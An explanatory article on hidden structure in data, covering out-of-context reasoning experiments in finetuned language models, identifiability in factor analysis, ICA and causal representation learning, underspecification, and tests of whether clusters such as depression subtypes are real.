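| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Right city named 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | The coin's bias | 22 of 24 models correctly sorted by whether their coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The formula | Most simple formulas stated, more complex ones often missed |
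| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | Average probability of 80% on the right value |

The coin result is weaker than it sounds because the models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly. But those trained on the 0.8 coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin did, and this difference was enough to tell the two groups apart. Even so, distinguishing the two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

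A model might also be right by chance, for example if it tends to answer "x + 14" whatever function it is asked about. For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about a different function, city or coin. On the 19 functions, a model that always answered with one of the 19 formulas, but hadn't learned which formula went with which function, would be right 1 time in 19 on average. Such baselines are another use of null data, and the models beat them on all five tasks.

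Alternatively, the models may have recalled some training examples and worked out the answer when questioned. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without finetuning it. This model essentially failed on locations, coins and parity, which suggests that the finetuned models had inferred the facts during training. The comparison is rough, because finetuning used far more examples and the researchers did not try to optimize the prompts.

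The models' performance varied widely between runs and with the wording of the question, especially for complex structures such as the mixture of functions. Models that could define two functions separately were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one after the other. The city models predicted distances to faraway places with an average error of 283 km but did worse for places near the hidden city, probably because such short distances never appeared in their training data. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning needed would be much more complex.

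That judgement is now out of date. GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, and newer models have long since replaced them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models to make choices that followed an unstated pattern, such as always taking the risky option. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that in some circumstances the models could then describe their own behaviour, for example by answering "I am risky". In the reading list *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) warns that the founding papers from 2023 used weaker models. For the related skill of combining several facts without writing down the steps, Evans first recommends recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt, describing them as a notable update on past work.

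In the arithmetic and finetuning experiments, the hidden structure was simple and the researchers knew it in advance. Modular addition is a one-line rule, and GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris before anyone labeled the city "City 50337". Because they knew the structure, Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every sum in the table, and Treutlein and colleagues could mark each answer right or wrong. A scientist who trains a network on data that nobody understands cannot check it this way. Good predictions alone do not show that the network has learned the underlying rule, since networks can predict orbits or board-game moves well without learning the rules behind them.

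## Whether the data can settle what the hidden structure is

When nobody knows the true structure, the first question, before checking any particular result, is whether even unlimited data of the same kind could distinguish that structure from the alternatives. Sometimes they couldn't, and more data then describe the distribution more precisely but don't help the analyst choose between the alternatives.

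A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observed variables:

if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every x, then θ₁ = θ₂

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a small example of a model whose parameters the data cannot determine. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive and tails if not. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. If μ and σ are both 1, the computer reports heads 84% of the time. The same is true if both are 5, so no number of results can show which pair the computer used.

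However, the flips do reveal the ratio. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) therefore defines identification for a target, which is whatever the analyst wants to know. The data identify the target if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and satisfies the assumptions.

### Rotations that leave the data unchanged

The classic failure occurs in factor analysis. Suppose the latent variables z are independent and standard normal, and each observed variable is a weighted sum of them. With the weights collected in a matrix A, and ignoring noise,

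x = Az

The means and covariances of normal variables determine their whole distribution, and the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Now let R be any rotation. Because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, replacing A with AR gives

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

The distribution of x stays exactly the same, so even unlimited data cannot favour A over AR.

Take the two exams from the PCA example, whose marks each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. One account is that the first exam measures a single ability, z₁, and the second exam mixes it with another:

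mark 1 = z₁

mark 2 = 0.8 z₁ + 0.6 z₂

Rotating the latents by 18° gives a different account, in which a general ability g helps equally on both exams and a talent d helps on the second but hurts on the first:

mark 1 = 0.949 g − 0.316 d

mark 2 = 0.949 g + 0.316 d

Both accounts imply the same variances and correlation. But for a candidate one standard deviation above average on both exams, the first account gives a second ability of 0.33, while the other gives a d of exactly 0. PCA always returns the account with g and d, but this is a convention, and the marks contain no evidence for it.

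### How non-normal latents help

A cloud of points from two independent standard normal variables is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and a rotated square is easy to recognise. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It assumes that the latents are independent and not normal. Its basic form also assumes that there is no noise and that there are as many observed variables as latents. ICA searches for the weighted sums of the observed variables that are as far from normal as possible. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal sums should be the original latents.

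Two coins show why this works. Let z₁ and z₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider a weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, which keeps its variance at 1. The average of its fourth power is

1 + 4w₁²w₂²

This average is 3 for a standard normal variable and 2 for an equal mix of the coins. It falls to 1 only if one of the weights is zero, so the sum furthest from normal is one of the original coins, perhaps with its sign reversed.

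Independent component analysis (ICA) cannot determine the order, signs or scales of the latents, which is usually harmless. One latent can be normally distributed, but if two are, any rotation of those two fits the data equally well. Neuroscientists have used ICA extensively to separate sources of brain activity that overlap in their recordings.

### Why nonlinear models fail

ICA depends on the observed variables being weighted sums of the latents. If they can be any smooth, invertible function of the latents, assuming that the latents are independent is not enough to identify them, whatever their distributions. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999, extending a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952.

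People's heights and weights illustrate the construction. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and together with height they reproduce the original data exactly. But we could also keep weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from body mass index. Each choice gives a different pair of independent "latent variables" that fits the data perfectly. Requiring the variables to be non-normal doesn't single out one pair, because we can transform each variable to have any distribution we like.

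This is a problem for research on disentangled representations, which aims to make each learned variable correspond to one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of independent latent variables has infinitely many scrambled versions with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. A method trained only on the images cannot distinguish the original variables from a scrambled version.

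Despite the theorem, a method's inductive bias could still happen to suit real images. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. The six methods they used all add a penalty to the variational autoencoder or adjust its existing one. For each method and dataset, they tried six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed.

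This would matter less if users could recognise a good run, but the researchers found no reliable way to do so without knowing the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not consistently correlate with the scores. Settings that did well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59% of the time on a different dataset, by the same measure.

### What restores identifiability

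Extra information can rule out the false solutions. The main kinds are these:

| Added information | How it narrows the choice |
|---|---|
| An auxiliary variable, such as a class label | The latents have to be independent within every class |
| Time | The latents have to be independent across every delay as well as at the same moment |
| Several environments | The same function has to turn latents into observations everywhere, while the latents' distributions change |
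| Interventions | A change to one latent has to appear as a change to one recovered variable |
| Sparsity | Each latent may affect only a few observed variables |

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that time and environments help because they add constraints. The percentile trick produces variables that are independent in one pooled dataset, but those variables will generally not stay independent within each of many environments or across time delays.

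Conditioning on a badly chosen auxiliary variable can make independent latents dependent. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* that this can happen when the variable is a common effect of the latents. For example, if a school admits pupils who excel at music or sport, its weaker musicians will tend to be good athletes, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population. The standard proofs also assume that the auxiliary variable does not help produce the observations. The angle of a robot arm's joint violates this assumption if the arm is visible in the images. Kim and colleagues then also need to assume that the function from latents to images preserves volume.

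Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove one of the more general results for latents that cause one another. Their theorem assumes that:

- the observations are a smooth, invertible, noise-free function of the latents, and this function is the same in every environment;
- each latent is a function of its direct causes plus normal noise;
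- the arrows between latents form no loops, and no effects cancel out exactly;
- the environments are numerous and differ in enough ways.

The theorem doesn't require knowing which latents change between environments, and several may change at once. But the last condition is hard to meet, since even three latents in a chain, Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, require at least 13 environments.

In return, unlimited data determine every arrow between the latents, but each recovered latent may be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause everything it causes. In the chain, Z₁ and Z₂ are recovered separately, up to relabelling and changes of scale. Z₃ causes nothing, so its direct cause Z₂ meets the condition trivially, and the recovered Z₃ may be a mixture of Z₂ and Z₃.

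Real measurements can violate such assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on an optical experiment in which coloured light passes through two rotating polarizing filters, and a camera and sensors record the result. The researchers set the latent variables themselves, which were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the filters. None of the methods recovered these variables consistently.

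One of these methods, which uses interventions, received 60,000 images from six environments. The variables it recovered had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true settings, and five runs with different seeds gave vastly different causal graphs. The images do contain the information, because a simple supervised model could predict all five settings from them. When a noise-free simulator replaced the camera, the average correlation rose to 0.89, so the most likely cause of the failure is noise in the images, which the method's implementation assumes is absent.

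### Causal graphs

The same problem arises when researchers have recorded every variable but don't know which ones cause which. Suppose stress, poor sleep and low mood are all correlated, but stress and mood are independent among people who sleep equally badly. At least three causal graphs fit:

- stress → poor sleep → low mood
- stress ← poor sleep → low mood
- stress ← poor sleep ← low mood

Ni uses three graphs of this form to show why the choice between them matters. If the relationships are linear with normal noise, all three can produce the same distribution, but reducing stress improves mood only in the first. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. The data can still rule out graphs that aren't equivalent to these three, such as one in which stress and low mood separately cause poor sleep, because stress and mood would then be uncorrelated overall.

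Many algorithms aim to find only the group of equivalent structures. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for latent variables. Its test finds which observed variables share a latent cause, even if the measurements are nonlinear and noisy, but it recovers the arrows between the latent variables only up to Markov equivalence.

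Non-normal noise can make it possible to tell which way an arrow points, for much the same reason that it helps ICA. Let X be +1 or −1, and let Y be X plus independent noise that is also +1 or −1. If we predict Y from X, the error is the noise, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so a linear model with an arrow from Y to X and independent noise does not fit. With normal noise this asymmetry disappears, and with nearly normal noise it takes a large sample to detect. A hidden common cause can also make the comparison misleading.

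### Reading the arrows from the variances

Some algorithms seemed to recover causal graphs remarkably well, even with normal noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to the simulated data used to test them. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows without loops.)

In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. This share averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance carried no information about causal order.

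An algorithm that minimises squared error can exploit this pattern. Suppose A has a variance of 1, and B is A plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The loss for A → B is the variance of A plus the variance of B that remains once A is known, which is 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the algorithm correctly chooses A → B. Converting A, but not B, from metres to centimetres multiplies A's variance by 10,000. The losses become 10,001 and 5,002, and the algorithm wrongly chooses B → A.

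The researchers wrote a deliberately crude method to show how well an algorithm could do by relying on variances. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms. After the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, these algorithms no longer recovered the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class. On real measurements of proteins in cells, the share of paths with rising variance was only 0.57, and the algorithms lost their consistent advantage.

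Rescaling doesn't remove every clue, because correlations between neighbouring variables also tend to grow along a simulated chain. It can also destroy legitimate evidence about direction, which the variances provide if all the noise terms have equal variance in the original units. Ni therefore regards standardization as a modelling choice that needs justification.

### Equal test scores, different models

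Identifiability concerns a model's parameters or structure. Someone who only wants predictions may not care about either, as long as all the models that fit also predict alike. But models that predict alike on the test set may predict differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

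Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and this rate is all we can learn about β and D from the case counts. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. To tell which forecast is right, we need more than early case counts, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

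Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection, was more accurate, but its accuracy still varied far more between copies on some distortions than on ordinary pictures.

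The team also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but the researchers judged the difference too large for the small sample to explain.

Underspecification differs from a shortcut that raises the test score. If predicting "cow" whenever the background is green gives the highest accuracy available, every well-trained model will tend to do so. In an underspecified problem, a model that relies on the animal's shape may score just as well as one that relies on the grass, and the random seed may determine which one training produces.

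### What a practitioner can do

An analyst can first try to build a rival explanation by rotating the latent variables, reversing an arrow, or offsetting a change in one parameter with a change in another, and then check whether the predicted data change. If they don't, the analyst can check whether the conclusion changes. In the epidemic example, both pairs of values predict nearly the same number of cases next week, so the analyst can rely on that forecast, but not on the forecast of the peak.

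Researchers can test a method on simulated data with a known structure to see whether it can recover that structure under good conditions. They should then break the method's assumptions one at a time, for example by adding noise to images or changing the units of a variable. A method that works only when its assumptions hold exactly is a poor choice for real measurements.

Refitting a small model from many seeds takes little compute and is often informative. Before comparing the results, the analyst has to remove harmless differences, such as the order and signs of the latents. The comparison should also cover the conclusions and the performance under changed conditions, since runs with similar test scores can differ in these respects. If the runs disagree, the analyst should either report the range of answers or collect information that can distinguish between them, such as an intervention,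 data from another environment or an outside measurement of one parameter.

Even if the runs agree, they may all be wrong. They share the same data, architecture and training method, so they may share the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure, which retrains a model after changing small details such as the seed, a "conservative indicator" because it explores only some of the models that fit. When Gamella and colleagues used the noise-free simulator in the optical experiment, all five runs of the intervention-based method produced graphs two errors away from the true one. PCA, which needs no seed, gives the same account of the two exams every time, although infinitely many others fit the marks equally well.

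## Testing whether clusters are real or would appear in structureless data

A clustering method may give the same answer on every run even when the data have no structure. Most clustering algorithms return clusters from any data. K-means divides a featureless cloud of points into as many groups as the analyst requests. Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, so it builds a complete tree even from random numbers. Indices for choosing the number of clusters don't solve the problem, because some number always scores best.

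Clusters nearly always differ from one another because the algorithm formed them that way, so testing for differences between them doesn't show whether they are real.

### A circular test

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and split them at their mean, which is roughly what k-means does when set to find two clusters. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. Within each half the standard deviation is only 0.6, because the cut has removed half of the range. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

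t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Researchers usually call a difference significant if t is above about 2. A value of 13 corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻²³, even though the data contain no real groups. More data make the error worse. With 400 numbers, t is about 26.

The test is circular because it uses the same numbers to form the groups and to compare them, and the usual table of t values applies only to groups chosen before looking at the data. A fair comparison splits other structureless samples in the same way. About 95% of samples of 100 from a single normal distribution then give a t between 11 and 15, so 13 is unremarkable. Two real groups of 50, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres four units apart, would give a t of about 21.

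This mistake is common in genetics, where researchers often cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, clustered 600 memory T cells, a single known type of immune cell. Ordinary tests for a difference between each pair of the three resulting clusters gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, point out that Seurat, a leading software package for such data, runs tests of this kind with a note to interpret the p-values cautiously.

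Holding out some of the data does not help. If we draw 100 new numbers and split them at the old boundary, t is again about 13, because we still use each number's value to assign it to a group. We can legitimately compare the clusters on a variable that wasn't used to form them, such as the patients' later recovery, but as Muthén concedes, a continuous trait can also produce such a difference.

### Correcting for the search

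Selective inference methods test hypotheses that the analyst chose by looking at the data. Gao and colleagues' version considers only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. Its p-value is the share of those datasets that would show a difference between the cluster means at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal.

To compute it, they keep the rest of the data fixed and slide the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres. The comparison set consists of the separations at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.

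In the example, the halves are 1.6 apart. If the true means are equal and we know the variance is 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. In an ordinary test, 1.6 is therefore eight standard deviations from zero. But suppose the number closest to the cut is 0.01 away from it. If the halves move 0.02 closer together, that number reaches the cut and the split changes. The difference is therefore at least 1.58 in every dataset in the comparison set, and it is 1.6 or more in 45% of them. The p-value is 0.45, so the split is no evidence of two groups.

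When real groups have centres four units apart, few points lie near the cut. If the halves can move 0.2 closer before the split changes, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. In effect, the test checks for a gap between the clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) gives much the same interpretation of its own version, which tests one variable at a time.

Gao and colleagues got p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 for the 600 T cells. When they mixed 200 cells from each of three cell types, the clusters almost exactly matched the types, and all three p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means.

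The corrected test can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters from a single species, the ordinary p-value was 0.004 and the corrected one was a sensible 0.59. But the corrected p-value was 0.71 for two clusters of different species that look clearly separate when plotted. The test had little power there because the clusters were almost as close together as they could be without the algorithm grouping the penguins differently. Hivert and colleagues describe a related failure when a third cluster lies between the two being compared, because those two can't move closer without changing the clustering. They suggest testing neighbouring pairs and combining the results, or testing whether the variable's distribution has more than one peak.

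Gao and colleagues' basic method assumes that the observations are independent and normal, with the same known variance in every variable. An extension allows correlated variables if their covariances are known. In practice, analysts have to estimate the variances and covariances, but the estimates depend on whether the clusters are real. In the example, using the variance within the two halves (0.36) instead of the true variance (1) would produce a significant difference in roughly a third of structureless samples. Gao and colleagues show that overestimating the variance is safe in large samples, though it makes real clusters harder to detect. For the penguins, they estimated the variance from birds measured in a different year.

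Even a correct rejection does not establish that there are separate groups, because each observation in the model can have its own true mean. Suppose we measure 100 adults' heights with an error of about 1 cm, enter that error as the known variation, and split the adults at the average height. The test will almost certainly reject, and correctly, because the taller half is taller on average, even though only our cut divides the adults into two groups.

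### Running the whole analysis on null data

A more general approach is to find out what the full analysis reports when the structure is absent:

1. Write down every step, including the selection of variables, the clustering, the rule for choosing the number of clusters, and the index that measures how good they are.
2. Create a dataset of the same size without the structure, by simulation or by shuffling the real data.
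3. Run every step on the null data and record the index.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,999.
5. Count the null datasets whose index is at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of null datasets plus one. This is the p-value.

The choice of null data determines what the p-value means. Suppose the dataset contains brain measurements and symptom scores for each patient.

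| How to make the null data | What stays the same | What a low p-value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign each patient's full set of symptoms to another patient | Correlations among symptoms, and among brain measurements | Symptoms and brain measurements are related |
| Shuffle every variable separately | Each variable's own distribution | The variables are related in some way |
| Simulate one normal distribution with the same covariances | Variances and correlations | The data do not follow one normal distribution |

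Shuffling every variable separately is a poor test for clusters because it removes correlation, which can improve the index on its own. For example, if two normally distributed exam marks have a correlation of 0.8, cutting the cloud of candidates in half across its long axis accounts for 57% of the variance. After separate shuffling, the cloud is round, and a cut through the middle accounts for only 32%. The real data would therefore score much better than the shuffled data, even though there is only one group of candidates.

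Data simulated from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real data give a stricter comparison than data without those correlations. The comparison can still mislead if the real data are skewed, because a single skewed population can appear more clustered than the simulated data. Growth mixture models found two classes in a single population for the same reason.

### Four subtypes of depression

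The best-known dispute over such tests concerns depression, a diagnosis that covers people with very different symptoms and responses to treatment. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported four subtypes based on brain scans. If doctors could identify such subtypes, they might choose treatments with less trial and error.

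The scans recorded activity throughout the brain while patients rested. The researchers correlated the activity of every pair of regions, which gave about 35,000 connectivity measures per patient. They kept fewer than 180 of these, the ones that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptom ratings in 220 patients. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the connectivity measures and a weighted sum of the symptom ratings that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The researchers grouped the patients by hierarchical clustering on their first two connectivity sums. They chose four clusters partly because that number maximised the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them.

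Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated these steps on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both, keeping 150 connectivity measures. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study. The researchers then repeated the analysis 1,999 times, each time shuffling the symptoms between patients and reselecting the connectivity measures. The correlation of 0.99 was not unusual in the shuffled data (p = 0.64).

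Such high correlations are easy to get by chance because the analysis has so many weights to adjust. In 187 patients, the best weighted sum of 150 random measures correlates at about 0.90 with a single random symptom. Also choosing the best combination of 17 symptoms raises the correlation to almost 0.99, even without selecting measures.

Selecting measures before the significance test adds a second problem. Dinga and colleagues searched about 640,000 correlations between 37,675 connectivity measures and symptoms. In pure noise, roughly 200 of those correlations would be stronger than 0.26. A standard significance test that ignored this search gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the canonical correlations as a whole. When the selection step was repeated on each shuffled dataset, the p-value was 0.99.

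Dinga and colleagues also used tenfold cross-validation, each time selecting the measures and fitting the weights without the test patients. In the test patients, the average correlations were effectively zero (0.07 and −0.07).

For the clusters, they used the Calinski–Harabasz index and the silhouette. A point's silhouette compares its average distance a from the other points in its own cluster with its average distance b from the points in the nearest other cluster:

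silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The silhouette index is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and about 0 if the clusters touch. Three clusters scored best on both this index and the Calinski–Harabasz index. The researchers then simulated samples of 187 points from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the two connectivity sums, clustered each sample, and recorded its best scores. These samples had no real clusters, but they often scored as well as the real data (p = 0.45 for the Calinski–Harabasz index and 0.19 for the silhouette).

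The original subtypes may still be real, because Drysdale and colleagues had evidence that Dinga and colleagues did not try to reproduce. Drysdale and colleagues assigned 92 more patients to the four clusters using only their brain scans, and the symptoms in each cluster resembled those of the original patients. Dinga and colleagues accept that this resemblance could not occur unless brain connectivity and symptoms were related. Drysdale and colleagues also reported that the subtypes predicted how 154 patients responded to transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain.

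The samples also differed. All the original patients were in a treatment-resistant episode of depression, and clinicians rated their symptoms. A quarter of the Dutch patients had an anxiety disorder without depression, 30% of the sample were not actively depressed when scanned, and all the Dutch patients rated their own symptoms. They were scanned at four sites, and average severity differed between sites, so correcting for site may have removed some real effects of depression. Excluding the patients who had only anxiety led to similar conclusions, but a relationship could still exist in severe depression and be too weak to detect in this sample.

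The criticism of the method is harder to answer, because the method can produce near-perfect correlations and an "optimal" number of clusters even in data with no relationship or groups. The original study did not test its clusters against such data. Its results in new patients support a link between brain and symptoms, but a continuous scale would explain those results as well as four types would. Dinga and colleagues argue that a scale would also be more useful to doctors. With subtypes, a small change that moves a patient across a boundary might lower the predicted chance of a response from 80% to 20%.

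### Later searches for subtypes

Researchers still disagree about the number of subtypes. The review *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists studies of resting brain scans that found two, three or four subtypes. But several newer studies have tested their clusters against null data.

In *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis*, Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters in 31 blood measurements from 688 people with depression. They ran 1,200 analyses, each with a different combination of algorithm, distance measure and index, and repeated them all on 500 datasets in which they had shuffled every variable separately. The number of clusters depended heavily on the method. Three of the algorithms always found a single cluster, while k-means did so in only 5 of 150 analyses. Overall, the results from real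 patients overlapped strongly with those from shuffled data. This negative result is striking because real data usually look more clustered than data shuffled in this way.

Beijers and colleagues found no robust clusters in blood measurements from depressed people, but this result isn't conclusive. They had chosen the measurements because their levels differed between depressed and healthy people, so they expected at least two clusters after adding 426 healthy people to the data. They again found no robust clusters. Either the method missed two real groups, or the groups differ on average but overlap too much to form clusters.

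Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, adopted two of Dinga and colleagues' checks. To reduce overfitting, they started from 41 measures of six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety, instead of searching thousands. In 801 patients, they settled on six clusters with an average silhouette of 0.065, which is very low but higher than nearly all the values from simulated normal data (p = 0.016). They considered 2 to 15 clusters and chose six partly because one of the clusters matched a prediction. Being able to choose the number probably doesn't explain the low p-value, since every solution with five or more clusters passed the test. The clusters also differed in symptoms, performance on cognitive tests and response to treatment.

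The result is good evidence that the measures don't follow a single normal distribution. It is weaker evidence for six types of patient, because a silhouette of 0.065 means that the average patient is barely closer to members of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster. A large sample can make a small departure from normality statistically significant.

*Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) clustered 272 patients by how well they could judge the direction of moving patterns. It found two clusters, one of 67 patients with impaired perception and one of 205 whose performance was in the healthy range. This clustering scored better than clusterings of both normally distributed and shuffled null data (p < 0.01 for each). The researchers also found two clusters in a separate sample of 63 patients, tested at other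 sites with other equipment, with 27% of patients in the impaired cluster. In both samples, the impaired patients had higher scores for cognitive symptoms (p = 0.03 each time), but not for depression overall.

Repeating the whole analysis on new patients makes this a stronger result than most. It is still unclear whether the impaired patients are a distinct group or the tail of a skewed distribution. A long tail of poor performers would also look more clustered than null data simulated from a normal distribution, would appear again in new samples, and could easily have more cognitive symptoms. Comparing the data with simulations from a single skewed distribution would be more informative.

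### Stable clusters may still not be real

Many subtype studies also report stability, which is how similar the clusters remain when the data or the method changes slightly. A common measure is the adjusted Rand index, which compares which pairs of patients two clusterings put together. It equals 1 if the clusterings are identical and is about 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance.

Clusters can be stable without being significant. Suppose we split 10,000 people from one normal distribution at their average, then do the same with another 10,000. The two cut-offs will be so close that they put more than 99% of people in the same half. The halves are extremely stable clusters, but they aren't real groups. Real groups can also produce unstable clusters. If three groups are at equal distances from one another and k-means is set to find two, it has to merge a pair, and which pair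 it merges can change from sample to sample.

Agreement between algorithms is also a form of stability. In *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, two other algorithms labeled fewer than 1% of patients differently than k-means did. The labels are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of k-means, but they could still be arbitrary cuts through a continuous spread of patients.

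Instability is still a useful warning. When Dinga and colleagues left out a single patient and repeated the selection of measures, the weights of individual symptoms and the clusters both changed dramatically. The original study had checked stability only after selecting its measures and computing the canonical correlations, so it could not detect instability in those steps. Stability also depends on how much data researchers remove. In Tozzi and colleagues' study, the adjusted Rand index was above 0.75 when they left out one patient at a time, but 0.35 for the six clusters when they left out 20%. The two most common of Beijers and colleagues' two-cluster solutions agreed on only 57% of patients, compared with about 50% for two random splits into equal halves.

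A stable and significant cluster may still reflect differences between scanners or hospitals rather than the illness, because those differences are also real structure in the data.

### Maps that exaggerate clusters

Researchers often look for clusters by eye, on a two-dimensional map of data with hundreds or thousands of variables. The most popular methods for drawing these maps are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Their maps often show well-separated clusters even when the groups in the data are barely separated.

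T-SNE first turns distances into affinities, which describe how likely each point is to be a neighbour of another. From the position of point i, the affinity of point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between two points, the sum runs over all the points other than i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i extends. The user chooses a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ to match. It averages the affinities in the two directions, places the points on the map, and moves them until the affinities computed from the map are as close as possible to those from the data, as measured by KL divergence.

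Adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities, and therefore the map, unchanged. It multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula.

Suppose there are two clusters, with every distance equal to 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding C has the following effect:

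| C | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette | t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | Two clusters |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.36 | 0.24 | The same |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 | The same |

In the last row, points in different clusters are only 4% further apart than points in the same cluster, but the map does not show this.

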